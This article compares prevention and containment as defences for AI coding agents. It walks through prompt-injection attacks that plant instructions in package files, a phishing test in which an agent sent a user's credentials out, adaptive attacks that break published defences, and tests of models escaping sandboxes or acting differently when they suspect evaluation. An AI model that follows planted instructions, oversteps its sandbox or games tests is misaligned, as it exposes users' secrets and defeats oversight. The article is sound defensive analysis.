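# Prevention and containment in AI agent security: when a second layer of defence can be relied on

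## What are prevention and containment, and what is the disagreement?

An AI agent is a language model with tools for acting on files, programs and services. A chat assistant leaves a person to act on its answer, whereas an agent runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes systems that pursue loosely specified goals over long plans, including some that start other agents to handle parts of the work.

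The model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives details such as a command to run or an address to fetch. Software around the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. A single call can delete a company's live database or push a secret key to a public code repository (Yang, 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*).

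In a common setup, a coding agent on a developer's computer can read and change the files of one software project, read a credential file that holds the keys to the company's cloud account, and use the network to download packages and look things up. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* starts from the fact that coding agents run with the same permissions as the person who launched them. This agent has all three parts of what McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, calls by the programmer Simon Willison's term "the lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside.

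Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, divides the sources of harm into users, the model and outside attackers in its May 2026 article *How we contain Claude across products*. A user may carelessly tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it, or may intend harm. As an example of a malicious user, the six agencies imagine an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

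The model can also do harm that nobody asked for. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates because they require restarts. If the coding agent can't make a test pass, it might use the cloud keys to alter the live database until the test passes. Anthropic thinks better models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so improving the model doesn't simply reduce this risk.

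Outside attackers mostly rely on prompt injection, which means placing text in something the agent reads so that it follows their instructions instead of its user's. This works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. For the coding agent, an attacker could hide an instruction in the description file of a downloaded package to send the credential file to the attacker's server. NVIDIA considers prompt injection the primary threat to coding agents. Attackers can also use conventional methods to attack the software around the model, without involving the model.

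### The two kinds of protection

Prevention covers the controls that try to stop an agent from choosing or starting a harmful action. Training can teach the model to ignore planted instructions. An input filter scans the package description before the model reads it. An action check examines each tool call and refuses harmful ones, such as an upload of the credential file. Human approval makes the agent wait until a person agrees. Action checks and human approval are both prevention gates, because a proposed action runs only if the gate allows it. According to Yang, a common arrangement is to use a list of rules to check the text of the action for patterns, then have one or more language models judge the action, and sometimes have a human review it.

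Containment limits, from outside the model, what the agent's actions can reach or change. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program, so that the program can access some files and not others. A virtual machine goes further and gives the agent its own simulated computer, which the owner can discard. Egress control limits which outside destinations the agent's environment can send data to and what requests it can make to them. With credential isolation, a separate program holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees them.

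Prevention lowers the chance that something goes wrong, while containment reduces the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Containment also doesn't depend on knowing the cause of the problem. As Anthropic points out, a key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected workaround.

In this example, the coding agent has both a prevention gate and a containment layer. The gate checks every command and allows or refuses it before it runs. The containment layer is a sandbox that lets the agent write only inside the project folder and connect only to a short list of destinations. The credential file stays readable because the developer wants the agent to test the project against the real cloud service. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code works in roughly the same way. It permits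 reading, permits writing inside the workspace and blocks the network by default.

Suppose the model follows the planted instruction and proposes a command that would send the keys to the stranger's server. If the gate recognises the command as malicious, the command does not run. If the gate misses it, the command runs and opens the credential file, but the sandbox blocks the connection because the server is not on the list. In this case, the keys get out only if both the gate and the sandbox fail.

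### Two distinctions that often run together

Security controls for AI agents differ in when they work and in how they reach a decision, and these two distinctions are separate. A control can work before or after the agent has chosen a harmful action. It can also be learned or deterministic. A learned control takes its decision from a trained model, so it can be wrong in ways nobody specified, while a deterministic control applies fixed rules and gives the same decision on the same input. All four combinations exist, although much writing on the subject treats prevention as early and learned, and containment as late and deterministic.

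| | Learned | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent chooses an action | Training; a classifier that scans web pages for planted instructions | A rule that keeps files from unknown senders out of the agent's reading |
| After the choice, before the action runs | A second model that judges each command | A list of forbidden command patterns |
| While the action runs | A detector that cuts off unusual network traffic | A sandbox; a list of permitted destinations |

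The traffic detector does not fit neatly into the usual division. It counts as containment because it limits what the agent can send from outside the model, but it can misjudge a case just as a model-based gate can. Human approval fits neither category, since a person is not a trained model and does not follow fixed rules. Designers can still decide in advance when a person must be consulted. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* recommends writing the triggers for human review into code, because if the model decides when to ask, its own reasoning or an attacker's prompt can lead it not to.

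A deterministic control can still be wrong. A rule list with a gap has the same gap every time, so an attacker who finds it can rely on it. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* acknowledges that a sufficiently novel command could evade the company's own command filter, which matches known dangerous patterns.

People disagree most about how to classify the deterministic action check. It is a gate, because it allows or blocks a proposed action before anything happens. But it also sits outside the model, and clever wording cannot change its rules. Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, places such a check in the wall of a "box" around the agent. Tool calls pass through a gateway with a fixed policy on which tools the agent may use and how. Amazon sells that policy layer. McKerchar puts designs of this type in a separate category, between stopping injections and assuming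 that an injection has already compromised the model.

What a check inspects matters more than what it is called. A pattern filter inspects the text of a command, but many different texts can have the same effect, and a harmless-looking command may start a script whose contents the filter never inspects. A sandbox acts on the attempt to open a file or a connection, whatever text led to it. With some tools, the text of a call determines most of what the call can do. McKerchar's example is a tool that lists a firewall's rules. The agent can only choose the tool and fill in its parameters, while a separate program holds the password and makes the actual request in a fixed form. A fixed check on calls to a tool like that comes close to being containment, whereas the same check on free-form shell commands remains a gate that harmful commands can get past.

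### Where the idea of layers comes from

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The term comes from military strategy. An army that defends in depth gives ground across successive positions, wearing the attacker down as he advances, instead of relying on a single line.

Nuclear engineers adopted the phrase and gave it a stricter meaning. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it as multiple independent and redundant layers of protection. Its fire rules, for example, require a plant to prevent fires, to detect and put out those that start anyway, and to ensure that a fire which keeps burning cannot stop a safe shutdown. The commission's guidance on changes to a plant also tells operators to keep the barriers independent and to preserve their defences against common-cause failure, in which several layers fail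 from one shared cause. These engineers treat independence as something that has to be maintained, because a careless modification can remove it.

The best-known model of layered defence is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason of the University of Manchester introduced in 1990. Each defence is a slice with holes that keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when holes in every slice momentarily line up. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts directly linked to the accident. Others are latent failures, which may lie dormant for a long time; a standard hospital example is two drugs in similar packaging. Critics say people apply the model too broadly and with too little other support. Its chief weakness for agents is that it does not show whether the holes lined up by chance or because one cause got through every defence at once.

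Computer security adopted defence in depth through the US National Security Agency, and the literature on AI agents has taken up the idea, specifying that the layers should be independent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for multiple independent controls, each covering the failure modes of the others. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that layers are complementary and that designers may not choose between them, because a check at the moment of action cannot fully undo the effect of poisoned data that the agent took in earlier. Neither paper quantifies these claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises this general practice of recommending layers without stating how much protection a layer adds.

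### Who holds which position

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had become public enough that Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, stepped in with *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mostly, as he put it, to referee. Many of the parties sell something that their position favours, though that is no reason to dismiss them.

Airlock Digital, which sells application control software that lets only approved programs run, argues in *Agentic AI Security Begins with Prevention* that prevention should come first. It gives three reasons: agents write new scripts that have no reputation to look up, detection tools often start work after the script has started running, and human review comes later still. Traefik, which sells gateway software for network traffic, similarly argues that if a fixed policy can describe a class of attack, a fixed policy should block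 it, rather than a judgement about behaviour.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as containment. A list of approved programs is enforced outside the model and applies regardless of the agent's reasons, so most of Airlock Digital's opponents would call it containment. The company also grants that approving programs is not enough, since a coding agent may need access to the project folder but not to the credential store. Alderson, an independent commentator, associates the AI laboratories' safety tradition with a purer prevention-first approach, in which developers align the model and use classifiers to monitor its inputs. He suspects that this outlook contributed to the sandbox escapes at those laboratories in 2026.

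Anthropic, at least in its engineering article, takes the opposite view. It advises designing containment into the environment first and steering the model's behaviour second, because every probabilistic defence misses something and a fixed boundary remains when it does. The company has a commercial interest in this being true, since a tight boundary lets customers run its agents with fewer interruptions. McKerchar, who writes for the security firm Sophos, reaches the same conclusion. He says that a decade ago defenders gave up trying to stop all malicious software, assumed that some would get in, and worked on limiting the damage, and that they should now assume the same about the language model. Sophos sells several of the controls he recommends, such as endpoint protection and network monitoring. After OpenAI disclosed that a test agent had broken out of its sandbox and into the live systems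 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, McKerchar called the incident more of a containment story than an attacker story. NVIDIA's security testers also put containment first, in that the three controls they consider mandatory all limit where an agent can send data or write files.

However, McKerchar calls even the basic guarantee of sandboxes weak, because agents have escaped from them. He also stresses that a sandbox does not protect against misuse of the tools and keys an agent needs for its work, such as the credentials in the file that the coding agent can read.

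The remaining camp wants layers of both prevention and containment. The six agencies place agents within ordinary security practice, with defence in depth and the fewest possible privileges. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the same document says people should still approve high-impact actions. The agencies, which have no product to sell, also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Microsoft, which sells cloud services and security products, says that no layer suffices alone but gives most weight to the application that a customer builds around the model, where permissions and review triggers are set. Stanley (2026), head of security at the data-software company dbt Labs, argues in *AI’s Jurassic Park Period* that agents which work around constraints call for judgement as well as containment.

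CrowdStrike, which sells the Falcon security platform, makes the strongest claim for layered defence. It surrounds its own agents with seven layers, including an isolated network, a check on every command and human approval for sensitive operations. It says that each layer is independent and that if one fails, the others will catch the failure. Its evidence is that none of its attacking agents has yet escaped. This cannot establish independence, because a single sound layer would produce the same record even if the other six shared a flaw. Researchers at Anthropic, setting out plans for alignment work in 2025, were a little more careful and hoped for many "largely-independent" lines of defence.

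Nearly everyone in this dispute would give the coding agent both its gate and its sandbox. They disagree about which to build first and, less openly, about how much the sandbox is worth once the gate has let a bad command through. The containment camp sees the sandbox as a limit that holds whatever the gate does, a claim that a single hole letting the keys out would disprove. The layered camp sees it as another chance to stop the command, and multiplies the two small failure rates on the assumption that the two controls don't tend to miss the same commands. The layered design can therefore tolerate such a hole, as long as the commands that get past the gate aren't also the ones that exploit it.

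## How far can prevention be trusted on its own?

The case for a sandbox depends on how many harmful commands reach it. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. If the coding agent's gate missed only one in a billion, few people would argue about the sandbox behind it. Published miss rates for learned controls are much higher, and they vary widely. Anthropic alone has reported attacks that worked about once in a thousand tries and one that worked 24 times out of 25. Most of the difference comes from who gives the harmful instruction and how it reaches the agent.

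### What learned controls miss

The learned controls on the coding agent are its training, an input classifier that reads web pages and tool results before the agent does, and a second model (the judge) that compares each proposed command with what the user asked for.

Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results live, even though this slows the agent down, because an attack leaves little evidence afterwards. If a poisoned result leads the agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

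The company's May 2026 article gives separate figures for the model and the judge. The model's figure comes from Agent Red Teaming, the security company Gray Swan's benchmark for susceptibility to prompt injection. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5 to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. An adaptive attacker knows the defences and adjusts the attack to them.

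These are good results by recent standards. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants sent 1.8 million attacks against 22 models, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, so the exact percentages for Opus 4.7 will soon be out of date, but the gap between attack success rates after one attempt and after a hundred is likely to last longer.

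The figure for the judge is for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or refuses commands in place of the user. The model misses about 17% of "overeager" behaviours, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. These cases involve no attacker, so the 17% is not comparable with the benchmark result.

Because harmful commands are rare, even a 0.4% false-positive rate can make most blocks false alarms. Suppose the coding agent proposes 10,000 commands in a month and ten of them are overeager. At these rates, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless commands, so about five in six blocks would be false alarms. Making the judge strict enough to catch the other two would block even more harmless commands. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

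Benchmarks also leave out slower attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found no benchmark, among the papers it reviewed up to April 2026, that tests attacks which build up over several sessions or hide in a model's training data. The survey cites one such attack, on agents' memory, that planted its entries 98.2% of the time. A single author sorted the papers, so the exact counts are uncertain, but Anthropic is concerned about the same gap. If an attacker plants an instruction in a memory file, the agent rereads it every time it starts, giving the attacker another attempt.

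### From one attempt to a hundred

A short calculation shows what repetition does to a small miss rate. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of another, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

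1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 9.5% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999^100), compared with the 5 to 6% that Anthropic measured.

Rounding alone could explain why the model appears to withstand persistence better than chance would predict. A rate reported as "roughly 0.1%" per attempt could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts. The measured 5 to 6% corresponds to between 0.051% and 0.062% per attempt, which also rounds to 0.1%.

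One better reason to distrust the formula here is that targets differ. Some scenarios may be nearly impossible to attack, while others have a weakness that many attempts would find. Suppose that only 7% of the scenarios can be broken at all, and that each attempt on one of those succeeds 1.4% of the time. The average over all scenarios is still 0.1% per attempt, but 100 attempts break only 5.3% of them, close to what Anthropic measured. Such differences always make the result lower than the formula's answer. As p, the success rate per attempt, rises, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts grows more and more slowly, so the very weak targets raise the average less than the strong ones lower it.

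Adaptation has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees an attempt fail learns from it and tries a different one, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. The measured figure combines the two effects, so it doesn't show how large either one is.

A result at 100 attempts does not show what would happen at 1,000, because it is compatible with three different outcomes. The independence formula gives 63% at 1,000 attempts. In the example where only 7% of scenarios have a weakness, the share of broken scenarios never rises above 7%, however many attempts the attacker makes. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts could exceed both figures.

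The defender does not control the number of attempts. An attacker can put one planted instruction into a popular package that 50,000 agents read. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the expected number of compromised agents is 50, whether or not their failures are independent, because expected values add. Dependence can make the actual number vary much more from one package to another. If the agents all run the same model, most such packages might compromise none of them and an occasional one might compromise thousands.

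An agent can make repeated attempts even without an attacker. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's documentation for managed agents that the model may try another route after it is blocked. If a judge misses 17% of overeager actions, at least one of three independent tries would get through 43% of the time. In practice, the chance is probably lower for three near-identical commands, because the judge will probably rule the same way on each. The judge is more likely to miss one if the agent tries three quite different ways of doing the same harmful thing.

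### When the harmful request comes from the user

In a controlled internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and got them to start Claude Code with a prompt supplied in the message. The prompt asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, among routine setup steps. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs.

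That is a success rate of 96%, against 0.1% on the benchmark. The two results do not conflict, because benchmarks of prompt injection test whether an agent will abandon its user's instructions for someone else's, whereas here the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own. The defences built into and around the model look for departures from the user's intent, so they had nothing to detect. An input classifier looks for text that tries to override the user, and there was none. A judge that compares the proposed command with the request would have found that the two matched.

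Twenty-five runs of a single prompt are a small sample. They are enough to rule out one unlucky run as the explanation for the result, but not to estimate how often other prompts of this kind would work.

Anthropic remarks that a human contractor who received the same script would have done the same thing. Some would, though a careful one might have asked why the keys had to leave the company. A judge could be as cautious if it flagged every transfer of credentials to an unfamiliar address, whoever asked for it. But it would also stop developers who are moving keys to a new server on purpose, and if the company lets users override the warning, an attacker can use a persuasive email to ask them to do that too. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment work in such a case, namely egress controls that block the transfer whatever the intent and file boundaries that keep the credentials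 out of reach.

The survey makes a more general claim, which it presents as a theorem. It divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Real attacks often leave traces in several layers, and a classifier may catch one of these traces by luck. But the phishing test comes close to a confined attack, because everything suspicious about it happened between two people before the agent started.

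After the test, the team shared the working attack prompt on the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Those agents might take in the attack text, so the team added a marker that would reveal whether any of them had.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most defences against prompt injection first appear in papers that test them on a fixed set of attacks, often written before the defence existed. A low attack success rate in such a test shows that the defence stops those attacks, but it is little evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who has read the paper.

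Zhan, Fang, Panchal and Kang (2025) tested that difference in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* by adapting attacks to each of eight published defences. The attacks bypassed all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

A larger study the same year, *The Attacker Moves Second* by Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its rules. The defences included trained models, filters and special prompting. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The study also included a competition in which some 500 people attacked the defences and together defeated every one.

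Both studies gave their attackers advantages that a criminal may lack, such as a large number of tries and, in some experiments, detailed knowledge of the model. Many of the defences were academic prototypes on smaller models. Anthropic's 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts suggests that a large developer can do much better than these prototypes by training a strong model to resist attacks. But 100 attempts is a fairly small number. The optimistic and pessimistic numbers differ largely because of how hard the attacker tries, which a company deploying an agent can't control.

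The two studies establish that a published miss rate depends on both the defence and the attack used to test it. The same classifier can have a miss rate near zero against last year's attacks and above 90% against someone who has studied it for a month. A miss rate from a fixed test set is therefore a poor basis for calculations about a determined attacker, though it is still useful for comparing models or estimating the damage from careless, mass-produced attacks.

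### When the model breaks the rules by itself

Prevention also has to deal with agents that overstep their limits without any attacker. In November 2026 Anthropic published a test of this called Siren, which gives models routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside that would help finish the task (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of these scenarios.

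A model counts as reaching outside even if it only looks, or tries to. The researchers separately counted cases where the model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the four newest models did this in 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

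These rates do not estimate how often agents do such things in ordinary use, as Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) notes, citing the company's own account. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, which ran without the safeguards that Anthropic's products add, so real frequencies should be lower. However, a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't. The newest models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers could not tell whether suspicion caused the restraint or whether both came from training, and they could not fully explain the improvement between versions.

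Clubic reports that explicit instructions reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68 to 96%. The instructions described the sandbox and set six rules, including one to stop and report if a task needed access the model lacked. With them, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. A reduction of at least 68% implies that Mythos 5 had reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without the instructions.

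The same page of rules nearly solved the problem in one model but left a large one in another. An instruction of this kind is easy to give and worth giving, but it is still a learned control, because its effect depends on how training has shaped the model. A company that replaces its agent's model therefore needs to measure the effect again.

The researchers also combined the rules with auto mode and a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* reports that the unjustified use of outside resources then fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. A measured 0% doesn't rule out a small true rate. If a model showed no such cases in 1,700 independent scenarios, its true rate would probably be below about 0.18%, because by the formula for repeated attempts, a model with that rate would still show none one time in twenty. The researchers built the scenarios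 from 26 sandboxes, so the scenarios were not independent and the real uncertainty is wider.

Anthropic doesn't treat such numbers as a reason to weaken containment. According to IT之家, the company warns that these measures cannot replace a correctly configured and patched sandbox. Exame reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents also states that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

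### Prevention by design

Some researchers assume that the model will sometimes follow bad instructions, so they design the agent to limit what following them can achieve, rather than trying to make the model recognise them. Three of the best-known designs date from 2025, and all three have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains 97 tasks in email, banking, travel booking and workplace chat, and 629 security tests that check whether planted text can divert the agent.

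#### CaMeL: separate the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. If the developer asks the coding agent to read a package's description file and install the version the file recommends, CaMeL fixes those steps before the agent reads the file.

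1. A first model, which sees only the developer's request, writes a short program: read the file, extract the version number, install that version.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the file, a second model reads the file and returns a value of the requested type, here a version number. This second model has no tools.
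4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against written policies, and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

If the file contains an instruction to send the credentials to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The program has no step that opens the credential file, and the instruction can't add one.

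The attacker can still influence the value that comes back. The file might recommend a version that the attacker has tampered with, and the agent would install it as planned. CaMeL therefore needs the records and policies as well as the separation. A policy could require that the version number of anything the agent installs come from a trusted source.

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% without the defence. The first version of the paper reported 67%, so part of the original gap came from the implementation. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. It struggles most when the plan depends on what the data contains. If the developer says "do whatever the open tickets ask for", a program written before the tickets are read can't list the steps.

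The paper describes several limits to the guarantee. It covers the agent's actions but not what the agent tells the user, so planted text can still make a summary false. An observer may be able to infer a secret from the pattern of the agent's actions, such as the number of requests it makes, even if no request contains the secret. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these require the user's consent too often, people may start to give it out of habit.

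#### FIDES: track where the data came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf, Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a different kind of system, FIDES. It lets the agent choose each step as it goes, as ordinary agents do, but keeps labels on everything the agent has read.

Each piece of data carries one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent reads something, the labels on its whole working context change to match the least trusted and the most confidential items in it. Before a consequential tool call, fixed software checks that the agent chose the action in a trusted context and that everyone who will receive the data has permission to read it.

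If this rule were applied strictly, a single email from a stranger would make the agent's context untrusted and block every later action of any consequence. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in variables. The agent sees only the variable's name and can pass the email along without reading it. If the agent needs a fact from the email, a separate model reads the text and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. An attacker can still change that answer but can't use it to send the agent new instructions.

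By design, the system blocks any call that breaks the policy, however persuasive the planted text was. On AgentDojo, hiding data in variables let the agent complete a wider range of tasks under the policies. The limitation is again in tasks where the untrusted text has to determine the next action. The agent must then stop, ask a person, or read the text and lose permission to act on it.

FIDES relies on correct labels. If the company marks a shared folder as trusted when outsiders can write to it, the checks will let through data they should block. Like CaMeL, FIDES does not prevent an agent from giving its user a misleading answer based on a misleading source.

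#### Progent: write rules for the tools

Progent (Shi, He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary software to check every tool call against a set of rules, and leaves the agent's internals unchanged. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and specifies whether to allow or forbid the call. For the coding agent, one rule might allow package downloads from two named registries, and another might forbid any tool from opening the credential file. The rules can also change during a task, for example to withdraw a permission once the agent no longer needs it.

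The first version of the Progent paper reported that the system reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. A later version reports 0% on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, with little loss in completed tasks or speed. These losses are much smaller than CaMeL's, partly because Progent has a weaker guarantee. It doesn't track where an argument came from, so it can't distinguish a payment to an account the user named from one to an account that planted text supplied, unless a rule lists the permitted accounts.

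Limiting an agent to the permissions its task needs does not stop an attack that stays within those permissions. If the agent may buy from any of ten shops and the attacker runs one of them, planted text can steer the agent to that shop. The survey also notes that harm can arise from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take. A rule that checks each call separately will not catch this.

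Writing good rules for every task is laborious, but the paper shows that a language model can write them from the user's request. This saves work, but the defence then depends on a learned model again, because the fixed check applies rules that the model wrote. To keep the benefit of fixed rules, an administrator has to review the rules the model proposes, or at least set outer limits that it cannot change.

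#### How the designs fare on the harder cases

The February phishing test shows which parts of these designs depend on the user's intent. CaMeL builds its plan from the user's request, so its first model would have included the credential transfer in the plan. CaMeL's separation of the plan from untrusted data would then have protected a malicious plan from outside interference. A policy against sending the credentials to outside recipients could have stopped the transfer, as could the confidentiality labels in FIDES or a Progent rule about destinations. In all three designs, the defence that still works when the user is deceived is a fixed limit on where data may go, which is close to what an egress control does.

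CaMeL also protects only partly against harmful actions that the model takes without an attacker causing them. It leaves the agent less room to improvise, because the program is written before the agent meets an obstacle that might lead it to overstep. But if the planning model puts a harmful step in the program, only the policies can block it. A person has to write those policies, and they protect only against harms that this person thought of.

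AgentDojo's tools make all three designs look better than they would with the coding agent. They do narrow things, such as sending an email or making a payment, whereas the coding agent's main tool is a free-form command line. CaMeL can record where a command came from, and Progent can check its wording, but neither can work out everything the command will do once it runs. To get the full benefit of these designs, a company would have to replace the command line with narrower tools, such as one for running tests and another for installing packages. Each replacement would make the agent easier to secure but limit what it can do.

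## Does prevention give an agent capability while containment takes it away?

A sandbox that only checks each connection's destination against a list of allowed sites stops the coding agent from sending keys to a stranger's server, but it also blocks useful packages from sites nobody thought to list. If the developer could trust the agent never to misuse the network, the list would be unnecessary and the agent could do more. The strongest argument for putting prevention first is that making an agent more reliable lets its owner give it access that containment would take away.

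Anthropic's history fits the argument. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access had since become routine, and the company thinks it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic also withheld one model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great.

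### How reliability buys access

Let p be the probability that a task ends in serious harm, D the damage that this harm would do, and L the expected loss per task that the owner will accept. The expected loss is p multiplied by D, so the owner can accept the arrangement as long as

D ≤ L / p

If p falls to a tenth of its former value, the permitted damage rises tenfold. For example, a company that accepts an expected loss of $5 per task can give an agent access to things worth $50,000 if the agent fails in one task out of 10,000, and to things worth $500,000 if it fails in one out of 100,000.

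On average the company is no safer after this improvement, because it widened the agent's access enough to offset the entire gain. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in its own deployments, where training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely while the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

Expected cost is a poor guide for a company that can't survive a single large loss. At 20,000 tasks a year, both versions of this agent have an expected cost of $100,000 a year. The less reliable one causes about two losses of $50,000, while the more reliable one usually causes none but has an 18% chance each year of causing at least one loss of $500,000. A loss that size would ruin a company with $300,000 in the bank. Capping D is much easier than bringing the chance of ruin below one in a thousand a year by lowering p, which would have to fall to about one in 20 million tasks.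 Confirming that rate would take some 60 million test tasks without a failure.

Owners also rarely know p well enough to divide by it. It depends on how often the agent proposes something harmful and how often the gate misses it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a 17% miss rate for auto mode, based on only 52 real cases. That is about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%, so the permitted damage is uncertain by a factor of three even before accounting for attackers. If an adaptive attacker raises a gate's miss rate from 1% to 90%, the permitted damage shrinks to a ninetieth of what it was. Wider access increases D and also makes the agent a more attractive target, which may increase p.

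### What false alarms cost

Prevention restricts agents too, since any gate that judges actions will block some legitimate ones. If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions and its errors are independent, a task that takes 50 such actions has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false alarm.

Auto mode does better than this. Its false-positive rate of 0.4%, which Anthropic measured on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, would let about 82% of 50-action tasks run without a mistaken block. A fast model, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks each action, and a slower model reviews whatever the fast one flags. The fast model alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and let only about 1% of such tasks run without a mistaken block. The second stage therefore restores most of the agent's freedom to act, but it also raises the share of overeager actions that get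 through from 6.6% to 17%. Like the owner of a sandbox, Anthropic can stop more harmful actions only by also stopping more useful ones.

False alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so more tasks run without a false alarm than calculated, while the others trigger the gate repeatedly.

A good gate restricts an agent only mildly, partly because a false alarm usually doesn't make the task fail. When auto mode refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and if nobody is there, the session ends. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

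Written instructions can also reduce an agent's capability. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of sensible rules, like those many teams keep in a project to guide agents. On hidden tests, three of the agents scored within 2.5 points of their results without the file, but OpenAI's Codex fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks, because one required a safeguard against processing the same request twice and the other required doing exactly what the task specified. Codex added the safeguard and failed tests that Dhuri had written on the opposite reading. The study was small, with one author and a single run of each combination, and the worst failures came from only four projects. Dhuri also found no real bugs of the kinds checked for, with or without the file, so the test could not show whether the file helps prevent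 them.

### What a boundary makes possible

The inequality can also be rearranged as p ≤ L / D. If a boundary caps the damage at $500 and the company still accepts an expected loss of $5 per task, the agent can fail in up to one task out of 100. A company that accepts that failure rate doesn't need a person to approve each step.

Claude Code started out with that kind of approval. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, with people paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a later approval rate of 97%.

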